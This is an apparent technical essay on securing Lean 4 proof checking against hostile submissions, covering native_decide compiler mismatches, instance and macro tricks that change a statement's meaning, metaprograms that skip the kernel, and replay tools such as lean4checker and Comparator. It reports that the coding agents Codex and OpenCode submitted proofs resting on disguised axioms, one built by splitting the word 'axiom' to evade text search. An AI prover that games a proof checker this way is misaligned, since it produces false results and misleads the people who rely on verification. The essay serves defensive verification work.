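The call was meant to sum the first five elements of a three-element array. The definition stopped at the end of the array and returned 6, but its `implemented_by` replacement returned the starting value, 0. Henrik Böving, one of Lean's developers, had a fix ready within an hour. The next morning another user reported that the repaired version crashed with other out-of-range limits, a problem Claude Code had found.

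cmlsharp suggested proving that the replacement matches the definition. The obstacle is that the two match only for arrays whose size fits in a machine word. Lean's documentation guarantees that every array's size does, but nobody can prove it inside Lean. A theorem could still take it as a hypothesis, and cmlsharp thought the crash made the case for one stronger.

The compiler can also be wrong without any override. In *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, Irving (October 2025) converted 2^64 to a 64-bit number, which gives 0, and subtracted 1. The result should wrap around to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, which is what the kernel computed, but the compiled program returned 1. Böving fixed this bug in under five hours. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a user of compiled Lean code has to trust that the overrides match the logic and that both Lean's compiler and the C compiler preserve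 the program's meaning.

Mathlib has had a bad override as well. Its operation `Shrink` replaces a type with a copy in a smaller universe, and the override relied on the copy storing its values in memory just as the original does. But if the elements of two types correspond one to one, their copies can be proved equal, even when the originals store their values differently. In September 2025 Aaron Liu used this to prove `False` in a thread started by Hernández (2025), *Cardinality model incompatible with Lean compiler*. The proof reinterpreted one type's data as the other's, so the compiled program gave different answers for two provably equal inputs. The override was an honest mistake, and Kim Morrison reverted it two days after Liu's post.

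### The string-slicing bug

The best-known case became public in September 2026, when the security company Trail of Bits published a short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the proof relied on `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that returns part of a string.

According to The Lean Language Reference's *Strings*, Lean's logic models a string as an array of bytes, while compiled programs use a different representation with its own optimized operations. Trail of Bits asked for a one-byte slice at an extremely large position in the text "a truly marvelous proof". The slice is empty by the logical definition, but the compiled function returned the whole string. Together, these results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any proposition follows from that contradiction, including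 Fermat's theorem.

Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside the theorem, but `#print axioms` listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` along with the three standard axioms. A judge who accepts only those three would have rejected the proof.

Weaker checks would have missed this mismatch. It was in Lean's own library, so the submission needed no override, and searching its text for `implemented_by` would have found nothing. The native axiom came from a real run in which the program returned `true`, and rerunning the computation with the same version of Lean would give `true` again, even in a clean copy. Evaluating the axiom's expression in the kernel would expose the fault, because the kernel gives `false`, but many legitimate uses of native evaluation involve computations too large for the kernel.

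Trail of Bits had found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The function also had a memory bug that could make it read memory the program had already released. A developer proposed a fix for the memory bug about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it roughly three hours after the report. Another contributor fixed the wrong answer within five days. Both fixes appear in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1* (2026), a release candidate dated August 10. Stable versions up to 4.33.1 still had the bug, and the stable release of 4.34.0 came on September 14.

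A judge who accepts native evaluation should therefore use a current version of Lean and rebuild old submissions after a fix like this. Unlike a replay, a rebuild runs the program again, so `native_decide` should fail on the false claim.

### Why input and output keep causing mismatches

Several proofs of `False` have used functions that read values from outside the program, such as a random number or a counter. In Lean's logic, an input or output action is a function that takes a state of the world and returns a result and a new state. Like any function, it must return the same result for the same state. The compiled program ignores the state and performs the action, so it can return different results for the same state.

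Carneiro's 2023 example was a definition that reads a random byte and tests whether it is at least 128. When Lean evaluated it twice, a quarter of the time the first answer was `false` and the second was `true`, which gave a proof of `False`. At that time `#print axioms` reported no axioms for the proof, so Lean's developers introduced the axiom `trustCompiler`. Their first version asserted `False`. Carneiro soon reported that automated tools had found it very effective for proving things, and the developers changed it to assert `True`.

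Part of the difficulty was that Lean defined the type of world states as `Unit`, which has exactly one value, so one could prove in the logic that the state of the world never changes. According to a comment in Lean's source, the type should become opaque. In the thread *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025), Carneiro argued that this would not be enough, because a program could save an old state and pass it to a later action. In the logic, this would restore the old state, but the compiled program would continue from the current one.

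*Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025) collects the known ways to exploit native evaluation. One of them, from Robin Arnez, reads a running count that Lean keeps of its own work. The logic treats two readings as equal, but the count rises between them. Rute pointed out that the argument fits inside a single tactic proof, with no new top-level definitions or overrides. A filter that inspects only the definitions a submission adds would miss it, though the axiom list shows that the proof used native evaluation.

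In July 2025, Rute tried the example on a new version of Lean and thought the developers had fixed the bug. Arnez replied that the compiler had only become better at simplifying that program, and a small change made the exploit work again. A known exploit that stops working is therefore weak evidence that the bug is fixed. Cameron Zwarich, who worked on the compiler, was preparing a fix at the time and wanted to prioritize bugs that models trained by reinforcement learning on Mathlib were likely to run into.

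### Looking for overrides after the build

A judge might want to permit native evaluation but check which overrides it used. Carneiro suggested in 2022 that a tool could list every `implemented_by` function that a computation can reach. This is much easier while Lean compiles the file than afterwards. The `.olean` file contains the compiled result but no record of the steps that produced it, as Carneiro explained in Voss's thread. Lean derives both the kernel's term and the compiled code from an intermediate version of the definition, which it doesn't store either, so an inspector can't repeat the compilation from the file and compare the results. Carneiro has also published a demonstration in which the usual inspections of the finished file would find no sign of an override.

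The judge has to control the compilation to be confident about the overrides. If a native axiom's expression uses only functions from trusted libraries, the judge can evaluate the expression in a copy of Lean that has never loaded the submission, so none of the submission's overrides apply. If the expression calls functions that the submission defines, the judge has to compile those too, with any annotations on them. Searching the source for the annotations isn't reliable, because a metaprogram can add one while Lean builds the file.

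For untrusted authors, the safest version of this policy rejects any native axiom whose expression mentions the submission's own functions. Its drawback is that it would reject a verified checker like the one Kaufmann and Saccomani wrote for multiplier circuits, unless a person first reviewed the checker's code and added it to the trusted libraries. Even this version would have accepted the string-slicing proof.

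### The dispute over trusting the compiler

Lean's developers and users have argued for years about whether native evaluation should count as proof. Leonardo de Moura wrote in Cheval's thread in 2022, "I deeply regret adding the reduceBool feature." The feature let the kernel run compiled code, but the user it was meant to help had never used it. De Moura described a "disaster scenario" in which Lean accepts an important result only because of a bug in the compiler or runtime. Native evaluation also kept independent checkers from verifying proofs that used it, and de Moura doubted that anyone would audit the compiler and the C code beneath it.

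Others in the thread thought the feature was worth having. A contributor named Mac found it useful for quick proofs about small programs, including those with `partial` and `extern` functions, which are otherwise very hard to reason about. Carneiro favoured degrees of trust, with native evaluation banned from most of Mathlib but accepted as a good choice for computations too big for the kernel. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that mathematicians already accept unverified programs in such cases. For example, the proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture relied on custom code for numbers below 10^30.

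The redesign Breitner announced in 2026 removed compiled code from the kernel and allowed independent checkers to check these proofs, which addresses much of de Moura's complaint. The disaster scenario is still possible, but the axiom list would now show which computation caused it.

Lean 4.34.0 requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer because bugs in earlier versions of GMP, the library the kernel uses for arithmetic on large numbers, could make Lean unsound in rare cases. These bugs weaken de Moura's claim that GMP is far safer than the Lean compiler because it is heavily tested and has a clear specification. The Lean Language Reference also describes a memory-management bug in Lean's runtime, fixed in the same release, that could let a crafted input produce a proof of `False` in the official kernel. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected. So even a proof without native axioms requires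 some trust in compiled code, and a second checker built on different software reduces how much is needed.

In 2025 Carneiro called the compiler "unsound by design" because any author can extend it with replacements that nobody has checked. Carneiro objected more to these overrides than to the compiler itself, and proposed banning `implemented_by` and `extern` or permitting only approved uses, and tracking the axioms behind `csimp` theorems. After the Mathlib bug, Zwarich similarly proposed that `native_decide` accept only overrides from Lean's core libraries by default, with an option to print the ones it used. The 2026 redesign only partly addresses these concerns, because a native axiom shows which expression Lean evaluated but not which overrides it used.

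Böving defended native evaluation inside `bv_decide`, arguing that the only overrides that can affect this tactic are in Lean's core, where people can review them. Carneiro agreed that reviewed code was different, but objected that nobody could tell from a finished proof whether `bv_decide` or something else had run the compiler. Carneiro also suggested checking small instances in the kernel. Böving answered that the evaluation includes translating the problem into a circuit again. In practice these circuits have hundreds to millions of nodes, and the hash tables that make the translation fast don't suit the kernel.

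The new axiom names record the tactic. This settles Carneiro's objection when authors are honest, but hostile authors can copy the names. The string-slicing bug shows that review of the core libraries can miss a mismatch between compiled code and its definition. Still, to exploit that bug, the attacker had to choose which function to run and give it an absurd input. Someone who can only call `bv_decide` chooses the problem and perhaps the certificate, but not the program. Böving's case seems sound for that tactic, provided the judge runs it.

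In the thread *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025), Mirek Olšák argued that native evaluation should eventually become trusted because the kernel can't match its speed. Olšák proposed verifying the compiler and having `native_decide` track the unsafe functions it relied on. Böving replied that Lean's developers did not want to repair a correctness proof every time they changed the compiler, and Böving thought separate, trustworthy engines for such computations were more realistic. De Moura had suggested a similar approach in 2022, using a much simpler compiler for these proofs that would be feasible to verify.

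Olšák is right about speed, as Szeider's terabytes of certificates show. But the 2026 redesign changed only how Lean records a computed result, which still comes from an unverified compiler. Another 2026 change made it possible for compiled floating-point arithmetic to disagree with the definition the kernel sees. Before the release described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the logic didn't specify how floating-point arithmetic behaves, so compiled arithmetic couldn't contradict it. That release added a logical model, and the kernel can now prove that 0.1 + 0.2 is not 0.3. If the model and the compiled arithmetic give different results, native evaluation can turn the difference into a proof of `False`. The developers compared the model with the native implementation on cases from a standard test suite, which makes a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule one out.

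Jason Rute argued in Voss's thread that nobody needs to verify the whole compiler. Lean's developers could remove the known exploits, so that proving `False` would require a real compiler bug. Authors could use `native_decide` for a first draft and replace it later. Developers could also write a fast tactic that produces ordinary proofs for common computations, or make the kernel faster and verify the improvements.

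Removing known exploits helps, but new ones keep appearing. Rute's survey in May 2025 was followed by the Mathlib override in September, the 64-bit error in October, the array bug in December and the string-slicing bug in 2026. Reducing the need for native evaluation looks like a more durable fix. In version 4.33.0 the developers changed `Fin.foldl`, which loops over a range of numbers, so that `decide` can evaluate it, and in 4.34.0 they introduced the faster Boolean operations. These changes rewrite library definitions without changing the kernel's rules. Building more operations into the kernel is riskier. Carneiro said in 2025 that the growing list of built-in operations had already led to two soundness bugs.

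Users can also replace native evaluation in a finished proof if the computation is small. GasStationManager wrote instructions for a Claude Code agent that replaces each `native_decide` in a file with an explicit proof. In tests on solutions by the AI provers Aristotle and Kimina Prover, every attempt eventually succeeded. Böving noted that the approach would fail for certificates of hundreds of megabytes, because the replacement proof would be as hard for the kernel to check as the certificate. AI provers mostly use `native_decide` for much smaller calculations, and Morrison urged their developers to turn it off by default.

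## Confirming that the theorem still says what was asked

A proof can have a clean axiom list and still prove the wrong theorem. A submission usually contains the theorem's statement as well as its proof, and Lean interprets that statement using whatever notation, names and definitions the file has set up by that point.

### How "1 + 0 = 0" gets a valid proof

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave this example (the comment is an addition):

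```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
-- from here on, `+` between natural numbers means multiplication
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

Lean uses `+` for natural numbers, real numbers, matrices and much else. For each type, a record called a type-class instance specifies which operation the symbol stands for. When the elaborator reaches `1 + 0`, it searches for an instance of `Add Nat` and writes the one it finds into the term. Lean's own instance, `instAddNat`, uses ordinary addition. Rute's first line declares another, `instNatAdd`, which uses multiplication, and Lean tries the newest instance first. With some detail left out, the left side of the equation can therefore become either of these terms:

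```lean
@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) 1 0   -- ordinary addition
@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instNatAdd) 1 0   -- in Rute's file
```

The kernel unfolds the second term to `Nat.mul 1 0`, computes 0 and accepts the proof. This is correct, because the statement it received is true. The usual checks don't reveal that this statement differs from the one a reader sees.

| Check | Result for `foo` |
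|---|---|
| editor's check marks | the kernel accepted the proof |
| `#print axioms foo` | no axioms |
| `#check foo` or `#print foo` | the statement is `1 + 0 = 0` |
| replay through a fresh kernel | no error |
| `#check @foo` with `pp.all` on | the term contains `instNatAdd` |
| comparison with a reference statement | the statements differ |

The Lean Language Reference says the check marks mean that the statement elaborated under the syntax and instances of the current file and its imports, which is true of `foo`. The printed statement is misleading because Lean displays every use of `HAdd.hAdd` as `+`, whichever instance it uses. The option `pp.all` turns off this abbreviation, but the reader then has to notice that `instNatAdd` is not `instAddNat`. A file can also change how Lean prints terms. According to the manual, some external checkers can print the raw term without the file's notation.

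Sometimes a tactic fails on an altered statement. In *Instance override phenomenon* (Jäckle, 2025), a high-priority instance made `+` mean subtraction, so `2 + 3` evaluated to 0 (subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero). Inside a proof, the tactic `dsimp` apparently still used ordinary addition, and Lean reported a strange error. Eric Wieser said this was arguably a bug. The error would not protect a judge, because a bad proof can use another tactic.

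### Other ways to change what a statement means

A file can use a macro to make a familiar symbol expand to something else, and it can even change Lean's commands. The known exploits listed in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) include metaprograms that change what keywords such as `theorem` do.

Names depend on context too. Inside `namespace Fake`, Lean reads `Prime` as `Fake.Prime` if the file has defined it, even though the library has its own `Prime`. Opening a namespace can also activate notation. In Mathlib, φ can mean Euler's totient function or the golden ratio, depending on which namespace is open.

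The `variable` command adds arguments to the theorems and definitions that follow it. An example in Lean's documentation declares two numbers, x and y, and then defines `double` as `x + x`. Lean makes x an argument of `double` because the definition uses it. Assumptions can enter a theorem in the same way. If a file declares a variable of type `0 = 1` and includes it, the next theorem becomes "if 0 = 1, then ...", which is easy to prove whatever comes after "then". *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) gives inconsistent variables as an example of a simple exploit. `#check` exposes this one because the printed statement includes the extra assumption.

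Finally, a submission can leave the statement alone and alter a definition that the statement uses. If the theorem's statement is `Good 7`, the elaborated term refers to `Good` only by name, so it is the same whether `Good n` means that n is prime or is defined as `True`. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could override the natural numbers or their operations and prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

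### What a ban would cost

Ordinary Lean depends on these features, which makes it hard to forbid them in submissions. The symbol ℕ, for example, is notation from a Mathlib file, and without that import an author has to write `Nat`. The Lean Language Reference's *Instance Declarations* lists `local`, `scoped` and a priority as standard options for an instance. People writing long proofs define notation for expressions they repeat and small macros for recurring sequences of tactics.

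A ban on new notation and macros would reject those proofs but not Rute's example, which uses neither. Extending the ban to instances, variables, opened namespaces and definitions would close more gaps, but few long developments could comply with it.

A narrower restriction works better for single theorems. The judge supplies everything up to the `:=`, and the generator writes only the proof. Lean elaborates the statement before the proof, so the proof can't change what the statement means. But the generator has to put all its lemmas inside the proof, which is awkward for long arguments and impossible for a project with several files.

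### Comparing elaborated statements

The more general remedy is to allow any notation in the submission and compare the resulting terms with a reference statement. Mario Carneiro's proof assistant Metamath Zero keeps trusted statements in one file and untrusted proofs in another by design. In Lean, the procedure is as follows.

1. A trusted person writes the theorem in its own file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Everything the file imports must be trustworthy too.
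2. Lean elaborates this file separately from the submission. The documentation for Lean FRO's *Comparator*, one of the tools that automate the procedure, warns against compiling the submission beforehand, because code in it could rewrite the reference file.
3. Lean builds the submission in isolation, and the judge looks up the theorem by name. If it is missing, the submission fails. Carneiro pointed out in Rute's first thread that a compiled file can be perfectly well formed and empty.
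4. The judge compares the two theorems' types as elaborated terms. James Hanson described the strict version in *Checking disproofs with comparator* (Olšák, 2026): the name, the universe parameters and the type expression must all be literally identical.
5. The judge compares every constant in the statement, then every constant those use, and so on until none are left. This step catches a changed definition of `Good`.

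In Rute's example, the reference term contains `instAddNat` and the submitted term contains `instNatAdd`, so the comparison fails at step 4. The judge still has to confirm that the kernel checked the proof and that its axioms are acceptable.

Comparing the source text is much easier, but even a comparison that ignores spacing and comments can accept a changed theorem or reject an unchanged one. It would accept Rute's theorem, because the text `1 + 0 = 0` is the same in both files even though its meaning differs. It would also reject a harmless change of notation, such as writing `Or P False` for `P ∨ False` or `Nat` for ℕ, although the term is the same.

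Altered statements seem to be uncommon among ordinary coding agents. *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (Patel, 2025) reports results for agents based on Claude and GPT models on benchmark problems. Of 371 solutions that compiled without `sorry`, 332 also passed SafeVerify, a comparison tool. Patel attributed most of the 39 failures to `native_decide` and a few to added axioms. However, these agents were not training against the check, and such training can make a rare trick much more frequent.

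### When the solver has to supply the answer

Some problems ask for an object as well as a proof. A minimal example, Morrison's *def-hole minimal example*, asks for a number and a proof about it:

```lean
def foo : Nat := sorry
theorem foo_def : foo = 37 := sorry
```

Any solution has to change the body of `foo`, so the strict comparison would reject every correct one. The judge therefore lists the definitions the solver may fill in and compares only their names, types and similar attributes. An instance can be left open too, but it needs an explicit name so the judge can find it.

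This exemption can cover more than the problem's author intended. According to its documentation, *SafeVerify* lets a submission change any definition that depends on `sorry`. If a complete function `g` calls an unfinished function `f`, then `g` also depends on `sorry`, so the submission may replace the body of `g`. The documentation suggests making `g` take a function as an argument, so that it no longer mentions `f`.

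A harder problem is that a solver can give a correct answer that is useless. *Comparator*'s documentation has an example that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The problem's author wants `ChallengeSolution` to be defined as `True` or `False`, but a solver can define it as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The statement matches and the kernel accepts the proof, but the proof doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, for every problem of this kind.

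If the answer has one standard form, such as a whole number, the judge can require that form or put the known answer in the reference statement. Joseph Myers mentioned problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, in the thread on the new verifier, as one whose answer has many legitimate forms. For such problems, someone has to read the proposed answer and decide whether it answers the question or merely restates it. The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, another comparison tool, does not try to define an acceptable "closed-form solution" and describes the question as perhaps philosophical.

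A program can also have the required type without being what was asked for. Niels Voss imagined a homework exercise that asks for a program which takes n and returns a larger prime. A student could prove that such a function exists, without constructing one, and then use `partial` to define a "function" of the required type that loops forever. Banning `partial` stops this trick, but Rute replied that the student could instead use Lean's general search function, `Nat.find`, once the existence proof is done. That program does return a prime, but whether it is an acceptable solution depends on what the exercise was meant to test.

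A solver may also discover that the reference statement is false. The simple remedy is to add a second reference theorem that states the negation. Mirek Olšák pointed out that this doesn't fully work for theorems with universe parameters. Such a theorem makes a claim about every universe, so a failure in one would refute it. But a Lean proposition can't quantify over universes, so the negated theorem has its own universe parameter and states that the claim fails in every universe, which is more than a disproof should need.

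If the problem includes an answer to fill in, a disproof has to rule out every possible answer. For a problem that asks for an `answer` of type `T` satisfying `P`, Axiom Math's tool requires a proof of `∀ answer : T, ¬ P answer`.

### Valid proofs that a strict comparison rejects

Literal comparison can fail even when nobody has changed the meaning of anything. Eric Wieser gave an example in *Track checking function in Pantograph* (Aniva, 2025). The reference statement says that no pair of numbers has a negative product:

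```lean
theorem foo : { (x, y) | x * y < 0} = ∅ := by sorry
```

The submission has the same statement and a proof, but first defines `bar` as the set on the left. Lean generates a helper function to take apart the pair `(x, y)`. In the reference file, that helper is `foo._match_1`. In the submission, Lean has already generated an equivalent helper for `bar`, so it reuses `bar._match_1`. The statements have identical text and equivalent meanings, but their terms contain different names. Aniva's tool rejected the submission, and Henrik Böving, who wrote comparator, said comparator and SafeVerify would also reject it.

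This also happens in ordinary proofs. In *applying theorem statements that contain "match* (Nelson, 2024), Lean reported a mismatch between two types that looked identical on screen. Nelson worked around this by moving the `match` expression into a definition. For reference statements, Böving similarly recommended keeping the target as a definition in a separate file that the submission imports but does not change. Lean then generates the helper only once. This seems the best solution where the judge controls the format, because the comparison can stay strict.

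The alternative is a more tolerant comparison. Two terms are definitionally equal if the kernel can show that they are the same by unfolding definitions and computing. Carneiro suggested using this directly, by asking the kernel to accept the submitted proof as a proof of the trusted statement. For Rute's example, a file that imports both could contain:

```lean
-- in the trusted file: def Target : Prop := 1 + 0 = 0
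theorem verdict : Target := foo   -- the kernel rejects this
```

The left side of `Target` computes to 1 and the left side of `foo` computes to 0, so the kernel rejects the proof. If the theorem had been `2 + 2 = 4`, the kernel would have accepted the proof despite the altered instance, because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. A strict comparison would reject that submission, but accepting it is safe because the kernel has confirmed that the proof also proves the intended statement.

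Rute objected that people don't usually train models on theorems whose statement is a single named proposition. Carneiro answered that the submission can state the theorem in full, as long as the kernel can match it to the named proposition's definition. For problems that also ask for a definition, Carneiro suggested bundling the definition and its proof into one object, but acknowledged that this works badly for definitions with universe parameters.

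A test for definitional equality can reject a statement that is equivalent to the original. Thomas Zhu said in *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025) that the team behind the AI prover Seed-Prover used this test on its final submissions and got a few false rejections. One cause was a standard header containing `open Classical`, which lets Lean treat any proposition as decidable by using the axiom of choice. A statement containing "if" includes a decision procedure, and the header can change which one Lean selects. The two procedures must give the same answer and can be proved equal, but the kernel can't establish that by computation alone. The team inspected these cases by hand and found no cheating.

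Böving thought the two statements in Wieser's example were provably but not definitionally equal. Aniva then found that they matched after unfolding every definition absent from the reference file, which suggests Wieser was right that enough unfolding would settle it. Böving still advised against clever comparisons in a checker meant for hostile submissions. One of Lean's functions for unfolding these helpers relies on stored information that the kernel never verifies, so a submission could tamper with it.

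How much false rejections matter depends on how the judge uses the result. In training, a few do little harm as long as they don't systematically discourage a legitimate style of proof. For a single important theorem, a person can look at the mismatch, or the author can restate the result in the form the reference requires.

### Whether the reference statement is the right one

A successful comparison shows that the submission proves the reference statement, but that statement may still misstate the intended theorem. In the discussion of standards for unsolved problems, Boris Alexeev, who has worked on AI-assisted proofs of Erdős problems, called such misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. The Lean community's guide points out that anyone can write a complicated definition and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`.

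These errors are often small. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so a formula copied faithfully from a textbook may mean something else in Lean. With other differences, someone who knows the problem has to decide whether they matter. For example, Patel's thread includes a formal version of a 1968 olympiad problem about n equations in n unknowns. The Lean theorem assumes that n is greater than 2, but the English text gives no lower limit. A proof of the Lean theorem would pass every check but not cover the cases of one or two equations.

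For famous problems, much of this work is done. Mathlib's maintainers have reviewed its statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. Timothy Chow considered it much harder to check that a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a new preprint, even with a cooperative author, because the average referee can't read the Lean version. The maintainers of Lean's benchmark lean-eval review each new problem before adding it. For programming problems, *Autoformalization of Coding Problems* (GasStationManager, 2024) proposed checking the formal specification against the test cases that come with the problem. A faithful specification should agree with them, but agreement doesn't prove that the specification is right.

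A proof often arrives with no reference statement. Rute suggested extracting one from the finished solution, which gives a person a short file to read instead of thousands of lines. Böving warned that generating it automatically from untrusted code is "an easy trap", because the comparison assumes that the reference is trustworthy. Rute's other suggestion is safer if the theorem is simple enough. Someone writes the statement afresh without using the solution, then proves it from the submitted theorem. A submission that relies on an altered `+` or a hidden assumption should fail at that step, but a misunderstanding of the original problem may go unnoticed if the person writing the new statement makes the same mistake.

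## Confirming that the kernel checked the proof

A theorem can match the reference statement and have no unexpected axioms in its axiom list even if the kernel never accepted its proof. Lean runs a file's metaprograms in the same process as the kernel, and they can change the environment and what Lean reports about it.

### What a metaprogram can do

Besides building terms, a metaprogram can add definitions and theorems, change Lean's options, print messages and start other programs.

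Most of this can't make an invalid proof pass, because the normal function for adding a theorem sends it to the kernel first. This example is simplified from Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, which describes Axiom Math's proof-checking service:

```lean
axiom hello_world : False
macro "fake_simp" : tactic => `(tactic| exact hello_world)
theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := by exfalso; fake_simp
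#print axioms one_eq_two
-- 'one_eq_two' depends on axioms: [hello_world]
```

The tactic's name suggests Lean's `simp`, so a reader who sees only the theorem might miss the false axiom, but `#print axioms` lists it.

Xin and colleagues report that on the benchmark FormalQualBench, the coding agents Codex and OpenCode both submitted solutions that built successfully but relied on a workaround of this type. One submission assembled the word `axiom` from two fragments while Lean was processing the file, so a text search would have missed it, but checking which axioms the theorem depends on reveals it.

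### How a proof can miss the kernel

Lean's environment is an ordinary data structure that Lean code can modify. *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) showed that a metaprogram could insert a bogus proof of `False` into it without calling the kernel. Lean treats everything in the environment as already checked by the kernel, so later proofs could cite the bogus one. When Kevin Buzzard ran `#print axioms` on a theorem that relied on it, Lean reported no axioms. The command lists the axioms that a term mentions, but it doesn't check that the term proves its statement.

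People in that thread disagreed about whether Lean should allow this. Arthur Adjedj wanted the kernel-checked function to be the only way to add a declaration, as it effectively was in Lean 3. Adam Topaz valued the control that Lean 4 gives its users. Eric Wieser gave a legitimate use, saving an environment and reloading it without rechecking everything, but worried that a badly written tool might skip the kernel by mistake. Mario Carneiro thought that was almost impossible to do by accident, because it requires a low-level function that nobody uses in practice.

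After the Lean developers fixed the kernel bug that Ramana Kumar had found, some people suggested in 2026 restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could write such an attack. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, called this misguided because an attacker could still write an `.olean` file directly or modify Lean's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations without help from the elaborator, "in its own process". Banning metaprograms from submissions will probably stop some simple tricks, but de Moura seems right that a ban can't replace the kernel's check.

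Using the option `debug.skipKernelTC`, which turns off the kernel's type check, takes much less skill. Searching the source for the option's name is weak protection, because a metaprogram can change options as it runs. Searching for `unsafe` doesn't help much either because, according to The Lean Language Reference, whether one of Lean's internal functions is marked `unsafe` is unrelated to whether someone can use it dishonestly.

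A file can also end early if it contains the command `#exit`, which makes Lean stop reading with a warning rather than an error. If the theorem comes after the command, the build succeeds without checking it. A `#print axioms` command that the judge added at the end of the file doesn't run either, so a script that only searches the output for forbidden axioms finds none. The script should treat a missing axiom report as a failure.

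Even a report that does appear may be false. Carneiro noted in Limperg's thread that a file can easily change what `#print axioms` does. A metaprogram can also print a convincing fake report or remove an error from the message log. Bugs can make a report false too. Thomas Zhu described one in Lean 4.19.0 in Rute's thread on a better checker. A change to parallel processing had made `#print axioms` ignore anything that was in the elaborator's environment but not in the kernel's, so it could miss an axiom if an earlier declaration had failed. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

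### Replaying the stored proofs

A judge can catch an unchecked proof by sending the stored declarations through the kernel again, in a new process that doesn't run the file's tactics or commands. Kim Morrison had a prototype working the day after Limperg's post, and the Lean FRO released it as lean4checker two days later. The kernel rejected Limperg's example on this second check because the supposed proof had type `Prop` instead of `False`.

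lean4checker reads the `.olean` file that the build produced. By default it starts with the environment that the file's imports provide, then sends the file's own definitions and theorems to the kernel. If the kernel rejects one, the tool reports an error. An option that was on during the build has no effect, because the tool never processes the source file.

When the kernel accepts an inductive type, it generates the type's constructors and recursors itself, so the first version of lean4checker ignored the copies stored in the file. Henrik Böving asked whether someone could exploit this, and Morrison confirmed that they could. A file could store a fake constructor, which the tool would skip, and a second file could then import the first and use the constructor in a proof. Within hours, Morrison changed the tool to require that the stored constructors and recursors match the ones the kernel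 generates.

Morrison also added the `--fresh` flag, which rebuilds the whole environment from nothing, imports included. According to Reservoir's *Deprecated* (Reservoir is Lean's package index), this mode uses a single thread and can be much slower. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026) documents the release in which lean4checker became part of Lean under the name leanchecker. For a file called `Submission`, the two modes are:

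```text
lake env leanchecker Submission           # trusts the imports
lake env leanchecker --fresh Submission   # rechecks the imports too
```

The independent checker lean4lean has a flag with the same name and meaning, as Reservoir's page for that tool explains.

The default is reasonable if the only imports are libraries like Mathlib that the judge built from a trusted copy, but it isn't enough if the submitter also wrote some of the imported files. Carneiro noticed this gap in SafeVerify, which replays a file's content but not its imports, according to its documentation on Reservoir. An attacker could put a malformed declaration in a second file, and SafeVerify would never check it. The judge can either use `--fresh` or replay each of the submitter's files separately. Carneiro considered separate checks acceptable if they cover every file, but warned that an imported file can contain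 initialization code, which may run when a checker loads the file.

Replay is also useful when a project's contributors are honest. The Lean Language Reference recommends it as a routine automated check, partly because it catches bugs in how Lean tracks the kernel's state while processing proofs in parallel. When Morrison proposed this check for Mathlib in 2023, replay added about six minutes to each run.

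A successful replay means only that the kernel accepted what the tool sent it. Rute pointed out that lean4checker would not have caught the 2025 bug involving the tactic `apply?`, because the theorem never reached the stored environment. So after the replay, the judge must also look up the theorem by name and list its axioms again. GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, said it collects axioms this way, and Carneiro thought the method was correct for any environment the kernel would have built.

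| What happened during the build | What the build shows | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| a metaprogram added an unchecked theorem | no error and no extra axiom | replay fails |
| an option turned off the kernel's check | no error and no extra axiom | replay fails if the proof is invalid |
| Lean stopped reading before the theorem | a warning | replay succeeds, but the theorem is missing |
| the file altered the axiom report | a clean list | the axiom list made after replay |

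### Malformed files and compromised machines

Replay relies on the `.olean` file being well formed. Lean maps the file straight into memory without checking that its pointers lead to valid objects or that its strings contain valid text. Joachim Breitner warned about this in Limperg's thread the day after the tool's release.

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) demonstrated this problem. A metaprogram gave the kernel a "number" with a form in memory that no natural number has. The kernel's fast arithmetic then produced contradictory results about its size, which led to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with `propext` as its only axiom. Because the `.olean` file preserved the malformed object, replay repeated the error, and both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof. Comparator first writes the proof out as text, which turned the object into the ordinary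 number 4,294,967,296, so the proof no longer type-checked and Comparator rejected it.

GasStationManager updated SafeVerify within hours to reject the `unsafe` definition that the example depended on. SafeVerify was already supposed to ban such definitions, but it looked for them after the replay, which leaves out `unsafe` and `partial` definitions. Böving thought the number itself was a distraction, because someone could probably craft an `.olean` file whose expressions point to the wrong parts of memory. In Böving's view, the only consistent defence is not to load untrusted `.olean` files. The patch stops Hanson's example, but Böving's argument applies to any checker that loads such files.

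These files can also be damaged by accident. Until version 4.34.0, a full disk could leave a truncated `.olean` file without any error, according to The Lean Language Reference.

Replay also repeats the kernel's own mistakes, because lean4checker uses Lean's kernel. Kumar's bug is one such mistake, and according to The Lean Language Reference, an attacker could exploit it even when the judge used comparator. Catching an error like that requires a different kernel.

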